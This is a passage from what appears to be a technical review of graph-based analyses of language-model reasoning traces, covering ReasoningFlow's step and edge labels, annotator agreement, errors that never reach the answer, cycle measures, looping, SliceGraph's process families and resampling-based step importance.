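These gains show that preferences among correct traces can help identify wrong ones. They don't show that shape alone is enough, because the reward model takes the text of the trace as input. Length could again explain some of the gains, since two of the four criteria reward efficiency, and Feng and colleagues found that for most models the shorter of two traces on the same question was more often correct. Measuring the graph's contribution would require comparing this reward model with one trained on DeepSeek's verdicts on the plain texts, using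 pairs of similar length.

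## Labelling the role of every link between steps

When Banfi and colleagues removed the edge types from their graphs, the remaining structure predicted correct answers hardly better than length did. Lee and colleagues rely much more on types. Their scheme, ReasoningFlow, labels every step with its role in the trace and every edge with one of 14 relations.

Premise edges alone miss much of a long trace. Lee and colleagues published a shorter first version of the scheme in June 2025, with 30 hand-labelled traces. In these traces, plans made up 24.0% of the steps, and only 41.0% of the edges linked a premise to a conclusion.

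### The node and edge labels

The paper's text gives eight types of node, but its table of definitions lists nine. The ninth is Context, which covers text from the user, such as the question. The other eight are for what the model writes:

- Reasoning derives something new from earlier steps.
- Planning announces what comes next.
- Reflection expresses an opinion or feeling about earlier steps.
- Fact, Restatement, Assumption, Example and Conclusion are special cases of Reasoning. A Conclusion is any answer to the question, including one that the model later changes.

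The edge labels fall into four groups.

| Group | Label | The edge runs from |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | a premise to the step that follows from it |
| | execute | a plan to the step that carries it out |
| | restate | a step to a repetition of it |
| | elaborate-fact | a general fact to a more specific one |
| | exemplify | a general idea to an instance of it |
| Plan | proceed | a step to the plan it prompts |
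| | verify | a step to the plan to check it |
| | decompose | a plan to a part of that plan |
| | backtrack | a plan to an alternative plan |
| Reflect | positive | a step to a remark that approves of it |
| | negative | a step to a remark that rejects or doubts it |
| | uncertain | a step to a remark that expresses uncertainty or confusion |
| Validate | support | a step to an independent step with the same result |
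| | attack | a step to one that contradicts or corrects it |

Lee and colleagues keep the rule that a step's incoming edges should come from the smallest sufficient set of earlier steps. In the first version, that set also had to include whatever a reader needs to understand the step's pronouns and symbols.

Linguists already had labelled graphs for ordinary prose. Rhetorical Structure Theory, for example, links clauses by relations such as cause or elaboration, but its graphs are trees whose edges never cross. Lee and colleagues estimate that they would have to delete about 42.6% of the edges in their own graphs to fit this form.

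### One passage with its labels

Four examples in their annotation guide concern the reaction between sulfuric acid and calcium hydroxide. The model has to balance the equation, and at one point it miscounts the hydrogen atoms.

| Earlier step | Edge | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen: 2 + 2×2 = 6? (Reasoning) | negative | "Wait, no." (Reflection) |
| Hydrogen: 2 + 2×2 = 6? (Reasoning) | attack | Each compound has 2 hydrogen atoms, so the total is 4. (Reasoning) |
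| H₂SO₄ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaSO₄ + 2 H₂O (Conclusion) | positive | "I think that's it." (Reflection) |
| H₂SO₄ + Ca(OH)₂ → CaSO₄ + 2 H₂O (Conclusion) | support | The same equation again (Conclusion) |

None of these is a premise edge. The correct count of 4 comes from the two chemical formulas, not from the mistaken 6, so a premise graph would contain both numbers without showing that the 4 replaced the 6.

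The correction in the counting example is harder to label. Step s7 both uses the 70 in s4 and corrects it. When Lee and colleagues measured agreement, they gave each pair of steps at most one label, so an annotator would have to choose between "infer" and "attack". That choice can later determine whether an error counts as used.

### Agreement between people and models

Four of the researchers labelled 31 traces of mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, with two people working independently on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

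α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Lee and colleagues obtained 0.885 for node labels and 0.919 for edges. The edge figure covers 122,630 pairs of steps, most of which presumably had no edge. Because alpha corrects for chance, agreement on obviously unrelated pairs can't explain a value this high.

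The conditions made agreement easier. The annotators had designed the scheme themselves, and they all worked from one person's division of the text into steps. The traces were also short, averaging about 68 steps, compared with 456 for QwQ-32B's AIME traces.

Annotator models then labelled 1,260 traces, containing 247,700 steps in total. The traces came from three reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS 120B) and two ordinary ones (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-32B). Each model answered 30 AIME problems, 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 24 debating questions, such as whether to prohibit flag burning. Google's Gemini-3-Flash labelled the nodes. A larger Gemini Pro model then listed the incoming edges of each step, one step at a time.

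To choose these annotators, Lee and colleagues tested several models on the traces they had labelled by hand. They also had one person correct the automatic labels on 30 of the 1,260 traces.

| Comparison | Measure | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | alpha | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| Annotator model with people | alpha | 0.820 | 0.677 |
| Annotator model with people | F1 | 0.865 | 0.646 |
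| Automatic labels with corrected labels | F1 | 0.909 | 0.869 |

The first two rows use the same measure, and the gap is much wider for edges than for nodes. People can apply the edge labels consistently, but the model doesn't apply them as people do.

### What an edge F1 of 0.646 means

F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

If precision and recall are both 0.646, about a third of the model's edges are wrong, and it fails to reproduce about a third of the human edges. An edge that connects the right steps but has the wrong label also counts as a mistake. Each type of node permits only certain edges, so some of the mistakes come from mislabelled nodes. The score doesn't separate those from edges that the model missed altogether.

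The quality of the full dataset may be somewhat lower. The Gemini Pro model failed three times in a row on 289 of the 1,260 traces, so Gemini-3-Flash labelled their edges as well, and its edge F1 was only 0.583. These 289 traces were probably the longest, since processing them took 754 million input tokens, compared with 442 million for the whole first pass. The tests also used steps that a person had marked out, while the full dataset uses automatic division, though Lee and colleagues report that the two usually lead to equivalent graphs.

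The score of 0.869 after correction is more encouraging but measures something different, because the reviewer started from the model's graph and changed what looked wrong. A wrong edge is easy to see, but to find a missing one, the reviewer has to think of an earlier step that the model didn't link, and a trace of 200 steps has 19,900 pairs to consider. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that agreement would probably be lower if people labelled these traces from scratch. But some edges that differ from the human reference may still be reasonable, and a reviewer would leave those in place. The model's real accuracy probably lies between the two scores. The correction covered only 30 traces, and most of the graphs behind the findings had no human review.

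Other groups report both better and worse agreement. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compares automatically generated graphs of 100 AI agent traces with graphs that experts agreed on. Agreement was 20.1% for edges labelled as causes and 36.2% for those labelled as contributing factors. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between people and a model on 25 traces, compared with 92.6% between people. But an expert had revised the model's prompts until its output matched the expert's own reading, and neither percentage is corrected for chance.

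When Lee and colleagues compare label frequencies over hundreds of traces, random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, but systematic ones don't. A finding that depends on a whole path of edges is also more vulnerable to labelling mistakes than one that depends on single edges.

### Reasoning models resemble one another

To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets, each made up of an earlier node's label, the edge label and the later node's label. A Reasoning node with a "verify" edge to a Planning node is one triplet. They then measured how far apart two models' triplet frequencies were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

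JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where D is the KL divergence. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping P and Q doesn't change it.

The divergence was 0.083 between the ordinary models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.010 between the reasoning models built on them, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. This fits the results of Jiang and colleagues, whose classifier did poorly at distinguishing QwQ-32B from a model distilled from R1. The same annotators labelled all the traces, so their habits could make any two models look alike, but this would apply to the ordinary models too. Trace length may explain part of the difference. Ordinary models write shorter traces, which contain fewer triplets, and small counts tend to inflate the divergence.

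The task had more effect than the model on how often each triplet appeared. Mathematics traces had more inferences from one Reasoning step to another, science traces had more conclusions that supported earlier conclusions, and debating traces had more plans that followed directly from other plans. But triplets describe only neighbouring nodes, so two models could use the same triplets equally often and still organise a long solution differently.

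### Checks along the way

Earlier research on checking focused on what happens after a model reaches its first answer. Lee and colleagues found that models check intermediate steps (local checks) more often than the final answer, 19.1 times per trace compared with 6.1. They identify a local check by any of three patterns: a plan to verify a step, a later step that supports it, or a later step that contradicts it. If a model announces a check and then confirms the result, the same check could match two patterns, so the number of separate local checks may be lower than 19.1.

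In some local checks, a later step contradicts an earlier one. These corrections generally seem to help. The original steps were correct 64% of the time and the corrections 84%, and the corrections contributed to a correct final answer more often (20% compared with 5%).

The two accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with real contradictions, though. If each correction replaces one step, both steps must have been judged correct in at least 48% of the pairs, but two contradictory statements can't both be true. Some of these pairs may rest on different assumptions. In others, the annotator may have drawn an "attack" edge between compatible statements, or the judge may have missed an error.

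The judge, Gemini-3-Flash, assessed each Reasoning step using only the question and nearby earlier steps in the graph. The researchers reviewed 153 of the errors it flagged and considered 61.4% real errors, 19.0% partly errors and 19.6% not errors.

### Expressed doubt and deliberate assumptions

The "Reflect" labels can be used to test whether a model's comments on its own work match the quality of that work. Across the three reasoning models on AIME and GPQA, 78.1% of steps that drew a positive remark were correct, compared with 66.2% for uncertain remarks and 45.6% for negative ones. The judge saw only earlier steps, so later remarks could not have directly influenced its verdict. In the debating traces, positive remarks also went with stronger arguments, as measured by human ratings of similar arguments.

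The size of the effect depends on the annotator. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to draw the graphs.

| Annotator | Positive | Uncertain | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini models | 78.4% | 59.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 73.5% | 63.2% |

The order is the same, but the gap between positive and negative falls from 29 percentage points to 15. A monitor could use expressed doubt as one sign of error, though it would raise many false alarms. Even with the Gemini labels, nearly half of the steps that R1 rejected or doubted were correct.

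Assumptions need separate treatment because a model may make a false one on purpose, as in a proof by contradiction. ReasoningFlow represents such a proof as an "attack" edge from the Assumption to a later Reasoning step. Lee and colleagues found 161 instances of this pattern and 2,514 of another, in which one assumption leads to the next, mostly when a model works through a list of possible cases. Together the two patterns cover 41.9% of all Assumption nodes. A verifier that treats every consequence of a false assumption as a mistake would wrongly penalise both proof by contradiction and case analysis.

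### Errors that never reach the answer

Ling and colleagues accepted a solution only if every step passed. This makes sense if the answer depends on every step, but in long traces it often doesn't. Lee and colleagues followed each erroneous step through the graph and found that 79.6% of the errors in reasoning models' traces never connected to a final answer, 6.0% connected to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one.

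These percentages appear to be simple averages over six combinations of model and benchmark, so GPT-OSS's 61 errors on AIME count as much as QwQ's 3,398 on GPQA. When all 8,134 errors are pooled, 82.8% are unused and 11.2% lead to a wrong answer, and 95% of the pooled errors come from GPQA.

| Model | Errors on AIME | Unused | Errors on GPQA | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 3,398 | 82.8% |
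| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 2,928 | 86.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61 | 63.9% | 1,409 | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7% | 438 | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0% | 405 | 28.9% |

The two ordinary models mostly have much lower unused rates, as expected from shorter solutions with fewer abandoned attempts. DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is a clear exception, at 90.0% in the paper's table, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the ordinary models as having low unused rates on AIME.

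### How missed edges inflate the unused share

Missed edges are a particular problem here because a missing edge can make a used error look unused, but never the reverse. Steps have only 1.3 to 2.0 incoming edges on average, so there may be few alternative routes to the answer. Suppose an error reaches the answer by a single path of five edges, and the annotator finds each edge with 80% probability, independently of the others. The graph then contains the complete path only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Spurious edges can make an unused error look used.

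The graph also determines what the judge sees. If the annotator misses a premise, the judge may mark a correct step as unsupported. That step is then wrongly counted as an unused error if the annotator also misses the edges leaving it.

The best evidence on missed edges is a manual check of 30 unused errors, half from AIME and half from GPQA. The researchers found the following reasons:

| Why the error was unused | Share |
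|---|---|
| The model switched to another approach | 40.0% |
| The model noticed and corrected the error | 33.3% |
| The model rejected the assumption behind it | 10.0% |
| The annotator had missed an edge | 10.0% |
| The step was an irrelevant fact | 6.7% |

If 10% of the errors labelled unused were in fact used, the share of errors that go unused falls from 79.6% to about 72%. That 10% rests on only three cases in a sample of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 27%, which would lower the share to about 58%. Most errors probably do go unused, but the exact percentage is uncertain. The reviewers would also have had to notice the missing edges themselves, in traces hundreds of steps long.

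The unused share for R1's AIME traces was almost the same with GPT-5.1's labels (89.7%) as with Gemini's (89.3%). This is reassuring, although both models could have missed the same distant links. The labels differed sharply on the remaining errors. With Gemini's labels, 7.0% of all errors led to a wrong answer and 3.7% to a correct one, while with GPT-5.1's, 1.1% led to a wrong answer and 9.2% to a correct one. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.1 misses more edges, but that alone should have raised the unused share, which barely changed.

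They interpret the unused errors, and those that lead to correct answers, as a sign that reasoning models handle errors unfaithfully. This seems too harsh for the one-third of inspected cases where the model noticed and corrected the error. Those cases also show that an "attack" edge doesn't count as use. In the counting example, whether an error in s4 counts as used would therefore depend on whether the annotator labelled the edge from s4 to s7 "infer" or "attack".

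Feng and colleagues' experiments with deleting failed branches suggest that an error may do harm even if no later step uses it. ReasoningFlow describes how the text fits together, but Lee and colleagues themselves found that its edges correspond poorly to the influence they measured by suppressing attention.

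## Merging similar steps: cycles and graphs of many runs

In ReasoningFlow, every step has its own node, even if it repeats an earlier step word for word. If similar steps share a node instead, the graph can show that a model returned to an earlier step. Steps from different traces can also share nodes, so one graph can hold many attempts at the same question. In both cases, the graph depends on which steps count as similar.

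### A trace as a walk over clusters

Minegishi and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. They clustered the lines of a trace by their average activations, using an algorithm called K-means. It places a fixed number of centres (200 by default) among the averages, assigns each average to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps. Each centre is a node, and a trace is a walk from node to node.

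The cycle count is the largest number of returns to any one node. In the walk A, B, C, A, D, A, it is two, because the walk returns to A twice. The code sketch in the paper's appendix instead counts visits to whichever node the walk revisits first, and it would include immediate repetitions unless an earlier stage removes them.

The diameter is the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes. In the example it is 3, because the shortest route from B to D runs through C and A. In the real graphs, the length of an edge is the distance between the two cluster centres it connects.

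The small-world index is high when a graph has tight local groups but short routes between distant nodes. It ignores the direction of the edges when looking for groups. For each node with at least two neighbours, one calculates the share of pairs of neighbours that also have an edge between them. The average of these shares is C, and the average length of the shortest routes is L. The index compares both with the values expected in a random graph:

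S = (C / C_rand) / (L / L_rand), where C_rand = k / (N − 1) and L_rand = ln N / ln k.

N is the number of nodes and k is the average number of neighbours. In the example, C is 0.78, L is 1.75, N is 4 and k is 2, which gives S ≈ 1.33.

### Reasoning models compared with base models

The table shows the share of traces with at least one cycle, using activations from 90% of the way through the network.

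| Questions | Reasoning model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61% | 13% |
| MATH-500 | 75% | 6% |
| AIME 2024 | 93% | 33% |

The gap was similar at the other four depths that Minegishi and colleagues tested. The reasoning model's graphs averaged about five cycles and had larger diameters than the base model's. The researchers conclude that cycles contribute to better reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the reasoning model's cycle rate rises with question difficulty. The base model's rate doesn't rise steadily.

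They also report that reasoning models have pronounced small-world structure, with an index about six times that of base models. But on AIME the index averaged 0.24 for the reasoning model and 0.04 for the base model, both below the usual small-world threshold of 1.

The index also overlaps with the cycle measure. C is above zero only if the graph contains a triangle, and a walk must return to a node to form one, so every trace without a cycle has an index of zero. If the averages include those traces, the difference in cycle rates (93% versus 33%) would by itself make the reasoning model's index almost three times as high.

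The results for model size are mixed. Among the distilled models, 90% of AIME traces contained a cycle at 1.5B parameters, 93% at 7B, 100% at 14B and 93% at 32B. With 30 problems, the gap between the lowest and highest shares is only three traces. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the 14B model reached 100% because it sometimes switched languages in the middle of a trace. Cycle counts and diameters were highest in the 32B model, which was also the most accurate.

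Diameters are hard to compare across models and layers because they depend on the scale of the activations. Activations in such models usually grow from layer to layer, which would increase the distances even if the walk stayed the same. This growth could explain the larger diameters in deeper layers, which the researchers interpret as broader exploration.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on two versions of s1, a set of 1,000 reasoning examples. The newer version led to higher accuracy on AIME 2024 (56.7% compared with 50.0%) and larger diameters. They propose using such measures to choose training data. In another test, they gave the model text from s1 and from LIMO, a similar dataset, before training it on either. The s1 text produced larger diameters and more cycles, so properties of the text itself, perhaps including its length, can produce such a difference.

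### Returns that happen by chance

A longer walk over a fixed number of clusters is more likely to revisit one of them, even if it wanders at random. Suppose each step moves to one of the other 199 clusters with equal probability. The probability that a trace of T steps contains at least one return is then

1 − (1 − 1/199) · (1 − 2/199) · … · (1 − (T − 2)/199).

| Steps | Probability of a cycle |
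|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 59% |
| 30 | 88% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

A model that writes 50 lines where another writes 10 would therefore almost always produce a cycle, even if it never checks its work. Reasoning models usually write much longer traces than base models, and harder questions lengthen them further. Minegishi and colleagues do not control for length, so their comparisons don't show how much of the difference comes from how the models reason.

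The gap between the models persists when the number of clusters changes. With 50, 100 and 200 clusters, 63%, 61% and 56% of the reasoning model's GSM8K traces had a cycle, compared with 14%, 13% and 12% of the base model's. The paper's main GSM8K figures, including those in the first table, match the results for 100 clusters, although the paper gives 200 as the default.

The small effect of the number of clusters also suggests that the returns are not purely random. Under the random model, reducing the clusters from 200 to 50 would raise the probability of a cycle in 20 steps from 59% to 98%. The real traces probably return mostly to a few common kinds of line that are grouped together however many clusters are used. These could include lines that begin with "wait", but also lines that contain only formatting, which would recur in any long text. A fairer test would cut both models' traces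 to the same number of lines, or compare each trace with random walks of the same length that visit each cluster as often as the trace does.

Banfi and colleagues merge only steps with the same content, but their graphs show a similar dependence on length. Repetition loops begin to appear in traces of about 35 to 45 steps. In the shortest third of the traces, merging removed no steps on average for any of the three models, while in the longest third it removed 19.2%.

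### How merging turns forward edges into cycles

When each step has its own node, every edge points to a later step, so the graph has no cycles. Banfi and colleagues begin with such a graph, but merging two similar steps can create a cycle, because the merged node keeps the edges leaving the first step and gains the edges leading to the second. In one of their examples, step 7 repeats step 3, so the merged node gains step 6 as a prerequisite. If step 6 depends on step 3, the graph contains a path from the merged node to step 6 and back.

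They interpret these cycles as revisiting and verification, but merging can produce one where neither occurs. Consider a proof that a whole number is even exactly when its square is even:

1. Assume that n is even.
2. Then n² is even.
3. Conversely, assume that n² is even.
4. Then n is even.

The premise edges run from step 1 to step 2 and from step 3 to step 4. If the annotator merges step 1 with step 4 and step 2 with step 3 as repetitions, the graph goes from "n is even" to "n² is even" and back. The proof itself contains two separate derivations in opposite directions, with no check and no circular argument.

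The merging procedure, called Union-Find, also joins steps that the annotator never marked as repetitions of each other. If step 5 repeats step 3 and step 9 repeats step 5, all three become one node. A single wrong label can therefore merge two unrelated groups of steps.

The human check of the edge labels provides almost no evidence about this risk, because the annotator model had labelled only one of the 95 checked pairs as a repetition. Banfi and colleagues explain that repetition is concentrated in long traces, which were impractical to label by hand. They also did not test how well unmerged graphs predict correct answers, so it is unclear whether the cycles help the classifier.

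*CoTJudger* (2026) uses a narrower rule. GPT-5 looks for equivalent steps in traces where some steps are already labeled "Repetition-or-Reclarification", and gives the same identifier to steps whose meanings strongly overlap. The resulting graphs resemble control flow graphs, which programmers use to show how a program can jump back to earlier instructions.

### Useful returns and repetitive loops

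A cycle can mean that a model checked a result, or that it kept writing the same thing. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in nine open reasoning models in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They count a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appears at least 20 times. For each problem from AIME 2024 and 2025, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one.

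All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones generally looped more. The 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped 76% of the time, and the 32B one, which the cluster study used, looped 37% of the time. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B, whose traces it was trained on. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of attempts at the easiest. Higher temperatures removed most of the loops.

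If Minegishi and colleagues sampled at a low temperature, some of their cycles may come from such loops. But loops are unlikely to explain why they found more cycles in larger models, because looping fell as model size increased.

Pipis and colleagues describe two traces in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck in different ways. In one, the model had to pair up twelve letters to make six words. It kept rederiving that each word was a sorted pair of letters, and finally repeated a single statement endlessly. When QwQ-32B continued from just before the final loop, it made substantial progress. In the other trace, the model was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. A mistake led it to a contradiction, and it restarted several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time.

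A cycle measure that excludes immediate repetition would not count a model repeating one statement endlessly, as long as each repetition is a single step. It would still count the failed restarts, which look like cases where a model finds an error and reconsiders.

To study the causes, the researchers trained small models from scratch to find a route through a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a hub, and five paths lead out from the hub, one of them to the goal. At every node, the training traces move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell which of the five paths is right spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each path 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3. At temperature zero, the model therefore goes back every time it reaches the hub, even though moving forward was more common in training.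 In general, if p is the probability of going back and n forward paths look alike, each path gets a probability of (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, going back is the most likely move when there are at least three such paths.

The trained model behaved much like this. At temperature zero, it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, whereas choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the probabilities. In a version where the training traces also explored wrong paths, the model's responses at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

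A second experiment came closer to reproducing the repeated mistake. The training traces took each of the five paths with equal probability and started over after reaching a wrong end. The model learned these probabilities with small errors that persisted from one visit to the next. At temperature zero, its first choice at the hub was the same on 80% of consecutive visits, so it kept taking the same wrong path. When the training traces were slightly more likely to take untried paths, the model stopped repeating itself and always reached the goal.

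In both experiments, going back was a normal part of successful training traces. The important difference is whether the model does something new afterwards. In the counting example, the model reaches 60 a second time by a new calculation, 100 − 40. A stuck model repeats the same nodes in the same order, which adds visits but no new edges. Counting new edges after each return would separate these two cases in a graph of specific claims. It works less well when a node stands for a whole type of step, because a new multiplication and a repeated one can fall into the same cluster.

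### Combining many attempts at one question

A single trace shows one way of reaching an answer. Global chain-of-thought analysis combines many traces from the same model on the same question. One method splits the traces into short pieces and merges those with the same meaning, such as "50 of them are even" and "there are 50 multiples of 2". Each trace is then a path through a shared graph. A coarser method labels longer passages by strategy, so the whole counting example becomes two nodes, one for adding the two counts and one for counting the numbers divisible by neither.

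With the check and the main calculation in separate traces, a merged graph of the counting question could look like this:

```
           ┌──> 50 + 20 = 70 ───> 70 − 10 = 60 ───┐
question ──┤                                      ├──> answer 60
           └──> neither: 40 ────> 100 − 40 = 60 ──┘
```

The combined graph shows that either calculation is enough, because some traces use only one. In the graph of the single trace, someone had to choose which calculation supported the answer. The combined graph can also show how often the model uses each route and where the routes rejoin.

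A merged graph can contain routes that no trace followed. If one trace goes from A through X to B and another goes from C through X to D, the graph also contains a path from A through X to D. Whether the model would ever take that path depends on whether X means the same thing in both traces.

### Routes through shared activity

In *SliceGraph*, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026) combine traces by the model's internal activity. They sampled 64 runs per question from each of three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, using 318 mathematics and science questions, which gives 954 combinations of question and model. They cut each run into slices of 256 tokens and recorded the most active neurons in each slice. The similarity of two slices is the number of recorded neurons they share, divided by the number recorded in either. An edge joins two slices if each is among the other's six most similar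 slices.

The researchers use cycles in this graph to find groups of slices that stay connected even if any one slice is removed. They call these groups biconnected components and treat each one as a shared state of reasoning. Because the edges have no direction, a cycle does not show whether a model returned to an earlier step.

They then compare runs by the components they pass through, giving rare components more weight. A component that every run visits has weight 1, and one that a quarter of the runs visit has weight 4. Suppose two runs share a component of weight 1, but one also visits a component of weight 4 and the other a component of weight 2. Their similarity is the shared weight divided by the total weight, 1/(1 + 4 + 2), or about 0.14. A standard algorithm for finding communities in networks then uses these similarities to sort the correct runs into "process families".

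Correct runs formed more than one family in 85.5% of the 954 combinations. On average, 76.6% of pairs of correct runs belonged to different families. Chen and colleagues call such pairs process isomers, since they reach the same answer by different routes.

### What the annotators recognised

Two blinded studies tested whether people recognise the same groups. In the first, two annotators read 72 pairs of slices, half from the same component and half from different ones. They judged whether both slices did the same reasoning operation, and their judgments matched the graph for 88.9% and 90.3% of the pairs. The two annotators disagreed on two of the 71 pairs for which both gave a definite answer.

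The second study, on families, provides weaker evidence. Annotators judged whether both runs in each of 77 pairs, taken from eight cases, followed the same high-level strategy. The table shows one annotator's judgments.

| Pair of runs | Same strategy | Different strategy | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Different families | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Two runs in the same family usually share a strategy, but runs in different families also share one about half the time. If these rates held for all the questions, only about 38% of the pairs of correct runs would use different strategies, although 76.6% of the pairs are in different families. That estimate is rough because the study covered few cases. The annotators also saw at most 15,000 characters of each run, probably less than half of an average one. Chen and colleagues explain that families capture finer differences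 than a named strategy does, and they define process isomers by the graph alone.

### How stable the routes are

The 76.6% depends heavily on the community algorithm's resolution setting, which controls how readily the algorithm splits groups. At the standard resolution of 1, the figure stays between 74% and 79% for different similarity thresholds. With the main threshold, it falls to 36.5% at a resolution of 0.5 and rises to 91.5% at 2.

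The existence of several families is more robust than their number or membership. When the researchers built the graph from half the runs and placed the other half in it, they still found more than one family in 91.0% of the cases tested. But the new families matched the original ones poorly, with a median agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 1 means identical groups.

About 46% of the variation in trace length lies between families, so the families partly separate long runs from short ones. Chen and colleagues take this figure as a sign that length does not explain the families, and more than half of the variation does lie within them. Still, comparing runs of similar length would be a better test.

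The results also depend on how slices are represented. Compressing the activations to 50 dimensions reduced the average number of families for one model from 5.14 to 3.38. Comparing the text of the slices instead left only 21 of the 954 graphs usable. The researchers argue that both alternatives lose real differences between routes. But the human studies tested only the main version, so they don't show that its larger number of families is more accurate.

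A larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-72B, had several families on only 67.3% of the questions. The researchers suggest that it solves many problems in nearly the same way every time. That explanation is doubtful for HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, where the model averaged 0.47 families per problem and only 13.3% of the 30 problems had more than one. At least 20 problems therefore had no family of correct runs, and the model probably failed most of them.

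The researchers also mapped where successful runs tend to go. In 67.6% of the 479 graphs suitable for this analysis, the parts associated with success formed two or more separate regions. When they randomly reassigned which runs were correct, the share rose to 85.4%, so the separation alone is weak evidence of several distinct regions of success.

Even a stable map of routes would not show how much any one step contributes. If 90% of the runs that pass through a node succeed, the step may have helped, or the model may write it mainly when the run is already likely to succeed. Distinguishing these explanations requires keeping the earlier text fixed and resampling from that step.

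## Measuring influence by resampling from a step

Bogdan and colleagues measure the influence of every sentence in a trace by resampling. They cut the trace just before a sentence, have the model continue to a final answer many times, and then do the same from just after the sentence. They call each continuation a rollout. If the two sets of rollouts end in different answers, the sentence changed the answer the model was likely to reach, whatever logical role the sentence appears to have.

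They ran R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten times on each of 1,000 MATH problems, chose ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They generated 100 rollouts at every sentence, which comes to about 14,400 for an average trace of 144 sentences and nearly 290,000 for all 20 traces. The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as those that start before the next, which halves the work.

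The choice of problems matters because a single sentence can have little effect on the answer to a question that the model always gets right. The researchers also excluded all sentences after the point where more than 98% of the rollouts gave the same answer. Their results therefore describe reasoning on problems that the model solves only some of the time, before it has settled on an answer.

### Stopping the model or letting it finish

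Earlier research often measured a step's importance by interrupting the model and making it answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues also used this method, which they call forced-answer importance. After each sentence, they added the words "Therefore, the final answer is", collected 100 answers, and calculated how much the distribution of answers had changed since the previous sentence. By this measure, sentences of active computation mattered most. When the researchers let the model finish its reasoning instead, planning and uncertainty management (which includes backtracking) mattered more than computation and fact retrieval.

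The counting example shows how the two methods can disagree. The percentages here are invented.

| Text kept up to | Answers 60 if forced | Answers 60 if allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| s4: "So the count is 70." | 5% | 60% |
| s5: "Wait, I counted the multiples of 10 twice." | 15% | 90% |
| s6: "There are 10 of them." | 40% | 92% |
| s7: "70 − 10 = 60." | 98% | 98% |

Forced answers change most at s7, where the number 60 first appears. But s5, which identifies the double counting, makes reaching s7 almost certain, so full rollouts change most at s5. Forcing an answer measures what the model can answer at that step, while resampling measures what it will probably answer if it continues. In one trace about a hexadecimal number, forced answers did not reveal the importance of a plan to convert the number to decimal at all, although accuracy jumped at that sentence when the model could finish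 its reasoning.

### Counterfactual importance

Let S be the original sentence, T the sentence that the model writes in its place, A the final answer when S is kept, and A′ the final answer when the model resamples from S onward. The simplest measure is the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers:

resampling importance = D( p(A′) ‖ p(A) ).

However, T often means the same as S, in which case the comparison reveals little about S. Counterfactual importance uses only the rollouts in which T differs in meaning:

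counterfactual importance = D( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ).

Suppose the answers split 80/20 between 60 and 70 when the sentence is present, and 40/60 when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is then 0.4 · log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38. It would be the same if 60 were the wrong answer, so it measures the size of the sentence's effect but not whether the sentence helped.

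A small language model converts S and T into lists of numbers, and a program calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity is below 0.8, T counts as different in meaning from S. Bogdan and colleagues chose 0.8 because it was the median for all pairs of original and resampled sentences, so about half of the replacements count as different by construction. Another set of traces would give a different cut-off.

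The filter may be least reliable for calculations. "So the count is 70" and "So the count is 60" share nearly all their words, so their similarity could well exceed 0.8. The filter would then discard the replacements that matter most, those with a different result, and calculations would look less important than they are.

### Steps the model would write anyway

Some sentences are overdetermined, meaning that the text before them largely determines their content. After s1, s2 and s3 in the counting example, nearly every rollout would add 50 and 20 next. Bogdan and colleagues found that replacements for computation and problem setup sentences differed in meaning from the originals less often than replacements for plans and expressions of uncertainty. They say that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of overdetermined sentences. It seems more likely to underestimate what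 their content contributes, because both sets of rollouts start from nearly the same text.

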